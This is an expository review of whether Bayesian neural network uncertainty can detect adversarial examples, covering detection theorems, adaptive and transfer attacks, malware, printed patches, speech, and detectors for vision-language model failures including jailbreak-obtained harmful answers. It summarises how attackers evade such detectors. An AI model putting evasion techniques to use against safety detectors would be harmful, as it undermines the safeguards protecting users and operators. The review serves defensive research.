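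LiBRe is not on the list, and Tramèr left out detectors that report only an AUROC because AUROC does not give the error rates needed for the formula. At LiBRe's budget of 16/255, an ImageNet detector with 76% clean accuracy, 5% false alarms and 5% misses against every possible attack would imply a classifier with at least 66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached only 30% at 5/255. Readers who took LiBRe's near-perfect scores as a claim about all attacks should therefore have expected the collapse reported in its appendix.

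The theorem does not prove that any detector fails. The classifier it constructs could not be run in practice, because the search in step 2 would be far too slow for a neural network. The implied breakthrough would be less surprising if slow classifiers could be far more robust than fast ones, but Tramèr argues that computation does not seem to be what limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples already gives perfect robust accuracy on the training images, and accuracy falls short only on new ones. This suggests that the limit is the amount of data, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector.

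Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match this pattern. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for perturbations up to 8/255. Rejecting inputs therefore roughly doubled the perturbation size that the system could withstand, which is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than those claimed for published detectors.

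Tramèr's theorem covers only claims about worst-case attacks. A detector that catches nine out of ten existing attacks, with no guarantee against new ones, implies nothing about robust classification. Most of the 14 papers had tested a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Defenders of BNN detectors can avoid the theorem by making weaker claims, and two of their usual replies do this by assuming that the attacker has limited knowledge.

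### Secret detectors and attackers without access

Keeping a detector's weights secret is a weak protection if the attacker knows the general method and has similar data. Carlini and Wagner tested this for dropout by splitting the MNIST training data in half and training one network on each half. They computed adversarial examples with full access to one network and tried them on the other. The examples fooled the second network and its detector 90% of the time. This rose to 98% when they allowed an average L2 distance of 4.23, which is 15% more distortion than the attack with full access had needed.

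Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They designed attacks to evade detection by networks trained from one random seed, then tested them on networks trained from another. The attacks failed against every type of network they tried, including MC dropout. The two studies used different data, but the difference in method may matter more. Carlini and Wagner required their images to fool many dropout networks at once and allowed the changes to grow. Malinin and Gales did neither, so their attacks were more likely to depend on peculiarities of one network.

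Other gaps in an attacker's knowledge seem to hinder the attack in some cases and hardly at all in others. Arce and colleagues attacked a small BNN that predicted the quality of wines from their chemical properties. An attacker who did not know the network's architecture shifted its average prediction about as well as one who knew everything. But in a linear model, an attacker with the wrong prior and a different dataset could not raise the predictive uncertainty at any budget tested. Arce and colleagues list obscurity as a partial measure that should not replace a secure design, which seems right.

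A weaker version of this reply assumes that the attacker has no access to the target network and does not account for the detector. Detection can work well under this assumption, but it may not need a BNN. When Malinin and Gales transferred ordinary attacks between networks on CIFAR-10, very few both changed the label and escaped detection, whether the detector used MC dropout or the entropy of an ordinary network's single prediction. In LiBRe's tests on ImageNet, by contrast, MC dropout and mean-field networks did poorly against transferred attacks, while LiBRe did very well. The benefit of a Bayesian detector against this attacker therefore depends on the data and the method, and an ordinary network should be among the baselines.

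Feng and colleagues left transfer attacks for future research. They note that people now often build BNNs from public pretrained networks, which would give an attacker a good starting point.

### Teaching a network to be uncertain about attacks

The most ambitious reply is to put adversarial inputs into the training data and train the network to be uncertain about them. Prior networks are the main example. They are not BNNs, because their weights are fixed, but they separate the same two kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. A prior network outputs one positive number α_c for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The prediction for class c is

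p_c = α_c / α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α's

and a larger α_0 means that the network is more certain of those probabilities. For two classes, the outputs (100, 1) represent a confident prediction. The outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both predict 50/50, but (50, 50) describes an image that is known to be ambiguous, while (1, 1) treats every list of probabilities as equally plausible. Training pushes the network towards (1, 1) for unfamiliar inputs, and a formula gives the mutual information without any sampling.

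Malinin and Gales trained two prior networks. Both used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and the second also treated FGSM images as unfamiliar. They compared the networks by the attack success rate, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the label and escaped detection. They set the detection threshold where this rate equals the share of clean images rejected. This measure is better than AUROC alone because it also credits the network when an attack fails to change the label.

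BIM and the momentum attack, computed with full access to the network but without taking the detector into account, had success rates above 90% against both MC dropout and an ordinary network. The rate peaked at about 80% against the first prior network and at about 15% against the one trained on FGSM images. Error rates on clean images were all between 8.0% and 8.5%, so the improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy.

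When the attack was also designed to preserve the uncertainty, it produced the target label almost every time on the ordinary network. On the prior networks it did so only 45% and 40% of the time, even with many more steps and a large perturbation budget of 40 intensity levels. The AUROC fell by about ten percentage points. Malinin and Gales concluded that with suitable measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", but they also called for tests with stronger attacks.

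The conclusion was less justified than the request, because the attack tried to swap the α's of the two leading classes while leaving all the others unchanged. An attacker only needs some wrong label with a score below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout failed because of a badly chosen objective, and this one may have failed for a similar reason. Training on FGSM images helped a lot against uninformed attacks but made little difference to how often the informed attack reached its target label.

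In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four models that output Dirichlet distributions, including a newer prior network. They used PGD aimed only at the label and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random scores give 50% and the worst possible ranking gives about 31%. On CIFAR-10 the prior network never exceeded 56% and fell to 35% at the largest attack budget. Two of the other models fell to 31%. None of the four models could detect PGD reliably with any uncertainty measure the group tried.

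Kopetzki and colleagues also added adversarial images to the training data, which made the predicted labels more robust but did not improve detection. This does not directly refute Malinin and Gales, because the two groups had sensible but conflicting goals. Malinin and Gales's best network learned to give attacked images high uncertainty, whereas Kopetzki's group wanted a network that ignores small changes and keeps giving the correct label.

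A related conflict appeared when the researchers computed guarantees that a small change could not move an image between the familiar and unfamiliar groups. At their lowest noise setting, the normally trained prior network gave a correct guarantee for 83% of CIFAR-10 images but only 4% of SVHN images. After training on attacks aimed at its uncertainty, the figures were 1% and 99%, so the training had mostly changed which group the network got wrong.

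Researchers have also tried adversarial training on BNNs. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues replaced the training images in the variational objective with adversarial versions generated during training. Roland Zimmermann then showed that much of the reported robustness disappeared under an attack that averaged over weight samples. Matthew Wicker and colleagues changed the objective to obtain guaranteed robustness, but Feng and colleagues say that Wicker's evaluation had the same double-softmax and gradient-averaging errors as the earlier papers. For HMC on Fashion-MNIST, correcting these errors would lower robust accuracy from 40% to around 6%.

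Feng and colleagues object that these methods are no longer approximate Bayesian inference. If the training data change whenever the weights do, maximising the ELBO no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Someone who only wants a working detector may not mind, since LiBRe's noise term has the same defect. A more practical worry is that adversarial training can make the posterior collapse onto a single solution, as Bao Gia Doan and colleagues observed. A detector would then have no disagreement to measure. Doan's group added a term to the objective to prevent this. But when Feng's group reviewed the field in 2024, all the work on adversarially trained BNNs had measured only whether the labels were right, not whether the uncertainty could detect an attack.

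## Tests closer to real use

Most of the experiments described so far, including LiBRe's tests on faces and everyday scenes, altered digital pictures pixel by pixel. Attackers outside the laboratory often face other constraints. A printed pattern has to remain effective when photographed, and a malicious program has to keep working after the attacker changes it. Researchers have tried Bayesian detectors on printed patterns, malicious programs and recorded speech.

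### Printed patches

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches, bright patterns that make an object detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. They computed 60 patches to fool three detectors, averaging over random positions, sizes and rotations so that the patches would work from different viewpoints. Twenty volunteers then photographed the patches in public places with their phones. A patch usually filled about 2% of the picture.

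The attack was much weaker when the patches were printed. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, made it report the intended object in 50% of digital test images but only 17% of photographs. They caused a false detection of some kind in 89% of the digital images and 43% of the photographs.

Braunegg's group adapted the dropout detector from Feinman's group to flag these false detections. They ran a Faster R-CNN that had not been used to make the patches, switched off a random half of the units in its second-to-last layer on each pass, and measured how much the predicted category varied across passes. They could not put dropout before the stage that picks candidate regions of the image, because each pass would then have picked different regions.

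The network made 4,428 detections with a confidence above 0.3 on the test photographs, and patches caused 273 of them. The group judged dropout variance effective at separating these from the rest. Adding a density score helped only a little. Many patches had produced a category other than the intended one, and the group took this as a sign that these detections lay near decision boundaries, where dropout variance tends to be high. They show the results as a curve over all thresholds and do not give a specific detection rate or false-alarm rate.

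The test was easier because these patches were not designed to keep the uncertainty low. The method can also score only the objects that the network detects. Some printed patches hide a person from an object detector, which leaves the method no detection of that person to score.

Braunegg and colleagues also tested a non-Bayesian alternative. They trained another Faster R-CNN to find the patches themselves, using ordinary pictures with adversarial patches digitally pasted in. On the real photographs, it had a recall of 98.1% and an average precision of 0.943. When they trained it with patches of random noise instead, the figures were 97.9% and 0.936. The network had evidently learned to find bright, busy shapes, and most of its confident mistakes were colourful objects with a lot of texture. The group expects that attackers could evade it with patches that look more like natural scenes. Still,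 like LiBRe's noise term, the result suggests that catching this kind of attack may not require a posterior.

### Malware

People who write malicious software already try to get past detectors, so malware is a natural test. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities, including MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. Each of these three used ten predictions per app. The training data came from a collection of 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps.

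All 24 detectors were accurate on unaltered apps. The simplest network, DeepDrebin, has two hidden layers of 200 units. In its ordinary form, it wrongly labelled 0.31% of harmless apps as malware, compared with 0.32% with dropout and 0.83% with variational inference.

Li's group trained a substitute network, altered malicious apps to fool it, and tested the 24 detectors on the resulting 1,100 apps. The stronger of their two attacks reduced the accuracy of DeepDrebin and a second network to 0.00% with all six methods. A network that classifies apps by their sequence of instructions remained 84% to 94% accurate because the attack had targeted other features.

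The group gives no rate for detecting these apps by their uncertainty, but one can estimate it roughly from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. For the two defeated networks, the score was 1.000 with dropout, variational inference and ensembles. A score that rounds to 1.000 means that the average predicted probability of "malware" was at most 0.05%. The average entropy was therefore below 0.005 nats, out of a possible 0.693, and so was the average mutual information, which can't exceed entropy. A system that rejected uncertain apps would almost certainly have let these through.

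Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used about 152,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which roughly one in ten was malicious. Their best method was Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several networks together and changes the weights θ_i of each one by

−(η/n) × Σ_j [k(θ_j, θ_i) × ∇loss(θ_j) − γ × ∇k(θ_j, θ_i)]

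Here n is the number of networks, η is the step size, and both gradients are with respect to θ_j. The similarity k is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 as the weights grow further apart. The first term lowers the loss, using gradients shared between similar networks. The second term pushes similar networks apart, and γ sets the strength of this push.

The group used ten networks or samples for each method. In one attack, they altered real Android apps while keeping them working. In another, they applied PGD directly to the network's input features. Both attacks in the table had a budget of 90 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The last column shows results for PDF files, with a budget of 7. The score is mutual information, except for the ordinary network, where only entropy is available.

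| Method | AUROC, working Android apps | AUROC, PGD on Android features | AUROC, PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.527 | 0.122 | 0.594 |
| MC dropout | 0.631 | 0.159 | 0.605 |
| Variational inference | 0.747 | 0.168 | 0.751 |
| Ensemble | 0.892 | 0.543 | 0.737 |
| SVGD | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.821 |

The two studies agree about dropout and variational inference, which ranked the apps altered with PGD almost in reverse. SVGD is the exception, and its result against PGD is impressive because PGD has defeated many other detectors, even though it isn't designed to lower their uncertainty. Doan and colleagues attribute this result to the force that keeps the networks different. They also tested 1,001 working samples of altered Windows malware and report results consistent with those on Android.

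However, the attacker in these tests knows everything about the model but tries only to get malware labelled "harmless". The obvious next test is an attack that makes all ten networks agree on that label. The claim that detection comes "for free" is also overstated, because SVGD trains ten networks instead of one and missed 8.3% of unaltered malware, compared with 6.9% for the ordinary network.

The same research group had already trained Bayesian malware detectors at a much larger scale, using a dataset of more than 20 million samples. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that robustness improved by up to 15% against stronger attacks. This is good evidence that training can reach production scale, but the improvement was in labelling samples correctly, not in using uncertainty to flag attacks.

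### Spoken digits

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a system that recognises spoken sequences of digits. They trained it on about 8,000 recordings, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The attacker had full access to the system and used PGD to make it output a different sequence, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 or 0.02.

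The detector computes the uncertainty at each moment of a recording and keeps the highest value. It fits a normal distribution to the highest values from 1,000 clean recordings and flags any new recording whose highest value would be unusual under that distribution, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table gives results for another 1,000 clean recordings and 1,000 attacked ones.

| Network | Word accuracy, clean | AUROC, entropy, 0.05 | AUROC, mutual information, 0.05 | AUROC, entropy, 0.02 | AUROC, mutual information, 0.02 |
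|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.989 | n/a | 0.997 | n/a |
| Variational BNN | 98.1% | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.462 |
| MC dropout | 97.3% | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.991 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of five | 99.4% | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.964 |

Detection was excellent, but the ordinary network matched the BNN. Mutual information, which Smith and Gal had recommended over entropy, performed worse than guessing for the BNN at the smaller budget. However, the BNN, dropout network and ensemble were harder to attack. The attack produced the attacker's chosen digits with an accuracy of only 40% to 70% on these three, far below the rate on the ordinary network.

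Taking the highest value over the whole recording probably explains much of the success, because an attacker who wants to escape detection has to keep the network confident at every moment. The attack in this test did not try to do that and targeted only the transcription. The system also recognizes only ten words, and Däubener and colleagues call for a test with a large vocabulary.

### Too many false alarms

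These studies mostly report AUROCs, and they tested on data in which attacks were common. In many real systems, nearly all inputs are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector would catch 95 attacks and miss five, but it would also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real, and a person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 835 hours to check them all.

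In general, if a fraction π of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If clean and adversarial inputs were equally common, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On the APRICOT detections, about 6% of which were caused by patches, 56% of its alarms would be correct. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 clean inputs, for at least half the alarms to be correct.

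AUROC hides this problem because it compares one adversarial input with one clean input, so its value does not depend on how rare attacks are. It also averages over all false-alarm rates, although a busy service can afford only the very lowest. To see how much this matters, suppose that the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The detector in the example then has an AUROC of 0.99, about the same as the speech detectors that used entropy. The table applies this model to the same million inputs:

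| AUROC | False alarms when the detector catches 95 of 100 attacks | Share of alarms that are real | Attacks caught if only 100 false alarms are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 248,000 | 0.04% | 8 |
| 0.99 | About 50,000 | 0.2% | 33 |
| 0.999 | About 3,200 | 2.9% | 74 |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the exact numbers will differ. BATer's results against the Carlini-Wagner attack on small ImageNet pictures show a similar gap. Small test sets make such gaps hard to notice. With 1,000 clean recordings, one false alarm is a rate of 0.1%, ten times the maximum acceptable rate for the service in the last column.

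The problem is less severe where attacks are more common. If 1% of inputs were adversarial, 16% of the detector's alarms would be real, which may be acceptable for scanning suspicious software. A second check on each alarm also helps. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones. But two detectors that react to grain or unusual textures will often make the same mistakes.

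### Clean inputs that change over time

A detector's owner sets the threshold using past clean inputs. If a new camera or a change of season then raises the uncertainty of clean inputs by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate in the bell-curve model rises from 5% to 12.6%. With a stricter threshold, false alarms increase by a larger factor, so one that gave 100 per million inputs would give about 640.

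Several experiments show that harmless changes can have this effect. Random noise raised uncertainty in the networks Rawat's group tested and in Gal and Smith's HMC network. Unusual examples of ordinary objects and the object detector's mistakes complicated the results on the APRICOT photographs. Braunegg and colleagues also tried a non-Bayesian method that flags any part of a picture that a trained network cannot reconstruct well, and it flagged foliage.

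In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) measured how new data affects networks that detect faked videos of faces. When a Bayesian ResNet-18 was trained on videos from all five generators, its mutual information averaged 0.018. When they left one generator out of training and tested on its videos, the average was between 0.036 and 0.151. The two tests used different mixes of videos, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is large.

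That rise would be a useful warning that the data have changed, but it would also flag many videos that nobody had adversarially altered. The network's uncertainty also did not match its error rate. It got only 18% of the videos right for one unseen generator and 71% for another, but its mutual information was lower for the first (0.090) than for the second (0.151). Making one of the other models, an EfficientNet, Bayesian also reduced its accuracy from 99.4% to 90.9%.

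Uncertainty can also stay low when the data change. Li's malware research group trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. Accuracy fell markedly as the apps got newer, but for most of the detectors the entropy stayed low on most apps. Variational inference helped in some cases. When the group moved from one collection of malware to another, variational inference raised DeepDrebin's accuracy from 64% to 83% but lowered a second network's from 69% to 58%. A detector's owner therefore can't rely on uncertainty to show whether accuracy has fallen.

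### Large vision-language models

The largest networks in use today make even ten complete copies impractical. One way around this is to give each copy a low-rank adapter, which is a small correction to the weights of a network that someone has already trained. Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, write the weight matrix of copy i as

W_i = W_0 + B_i × A_i

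where all copies share the trained matrix W_0. If W_0 has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B_i can have 1,000 rows and four columns, and A_i four rows and 1,000 columns. Each copy then adds 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Bella trains the adapters with SVGD, so that the copies repel one another.

Bella stores five versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in 439 megabytes. Five full copies take up 2,222 megabytes, and a single copy takes up 433. Bella's accuracy on ImageNet was 78.2%, compared with 76.9% for the single network and 79.4% for the five full copies. Averaging the predictions still requires an output from every version, so Bella saves much less computation at prediction time than it saves storage.

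Doan and colleagues also applied Bella to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.5%. Average entropy was 0.325 for correct answers and 0.595 for wrong ones, only slightly further apart than the ordinary model's 0.334 and 0.592.

The adversarial test of Bella used CLIP with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and measured how many labels stayed correct. Bella resisted the attack better than a single network but slightly less well than the full copies, a shortfall the paper attributes to the greater variety among full copies. The test did not measure whether disagreement between the copies exposed the attack. FGSM is also the attack that has most often made Bayesian detectors look better than they are, so a test with PGD and a detection score would be much more informative.

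Another approach avoids weight sampling. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, consider classical Bayesian methods too demanding for such models. Their method needs no extra training and only one pass through the model. It treats each feature entering the final layer as evidence for or against each candidate for the next word or word fragment.

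For every candidate, the method adds up the supporting evidence e⁺ and the opposing evidence e⁻, and turns each total into a degree of belief:

belief for = 1 − exp(−e⁺), belief against = 1 − exp(−e⁻)

It then computes a conflict score, which is high when there is strong evidence on both sides, and an ignorance score, which is high when there is little opposing evidence to rule candidates out. With a single candidate, conflict is the product of the two beliefs and ignorance is exp(−e⁻). If e⁺ and e⁻ are both 2, conflict is 0.75 and ignorance is 0.14. If both are 0.1, conflict is 0.01 and ignorance is 0.90. The two scores can distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence, even though the candidate's probability might be the same in both cases.

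Huang's group tested the method on four vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on four kinds of failure: invented content, harmful answers obtained by tricking the model, adversarial images, and unfamiliar images. Conflict improved AUROC by 10.4% over strong competing methods, and ignorance improved it by 7.5%. These gains are relative, so a 10.4% gain would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.77. Invented content was associated with high conflict, and unfamiliar images with high ignorance.

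The method takes little enough compute to run on every input, which is an advantage over sampling. For adversarial pictures, it has the same weakness as a Bayesian final layer, because it depends on the picture only through the last features. The scores are also simple functions of those features, so an attacker with full access could include them in the attack's objective.

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) samples answers instead of weights. It asks one fixed model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It combines this with an estimate of how ambiguous the image and question are to predict whether the answer is correct. The method is designed for ordinary errors and invented content, and a successful attack may not produce varied answers. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL, the model's answers to several questions often stayed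 consistent with the attacker's object. If repeated answers to one question were equally consistent, measuring their diversity would not reveal the attack.

### Evidence of deployment

Wenzel's group knew of no publicised industrial use of a BNN in early 2020. In 2024, Doan and colleagues wrote that practical use of Bayesian methods had "faded to near insignificance", which they blamed on the computation required. Companies may still use BNNs privately, since they have good reason to keep their security systems secret. The experiments on patches, malware and speech all used datasets assembled by researchers, so they do not show how often a detector would raise an alarm in a working service, or how many of those alarms would be correct.
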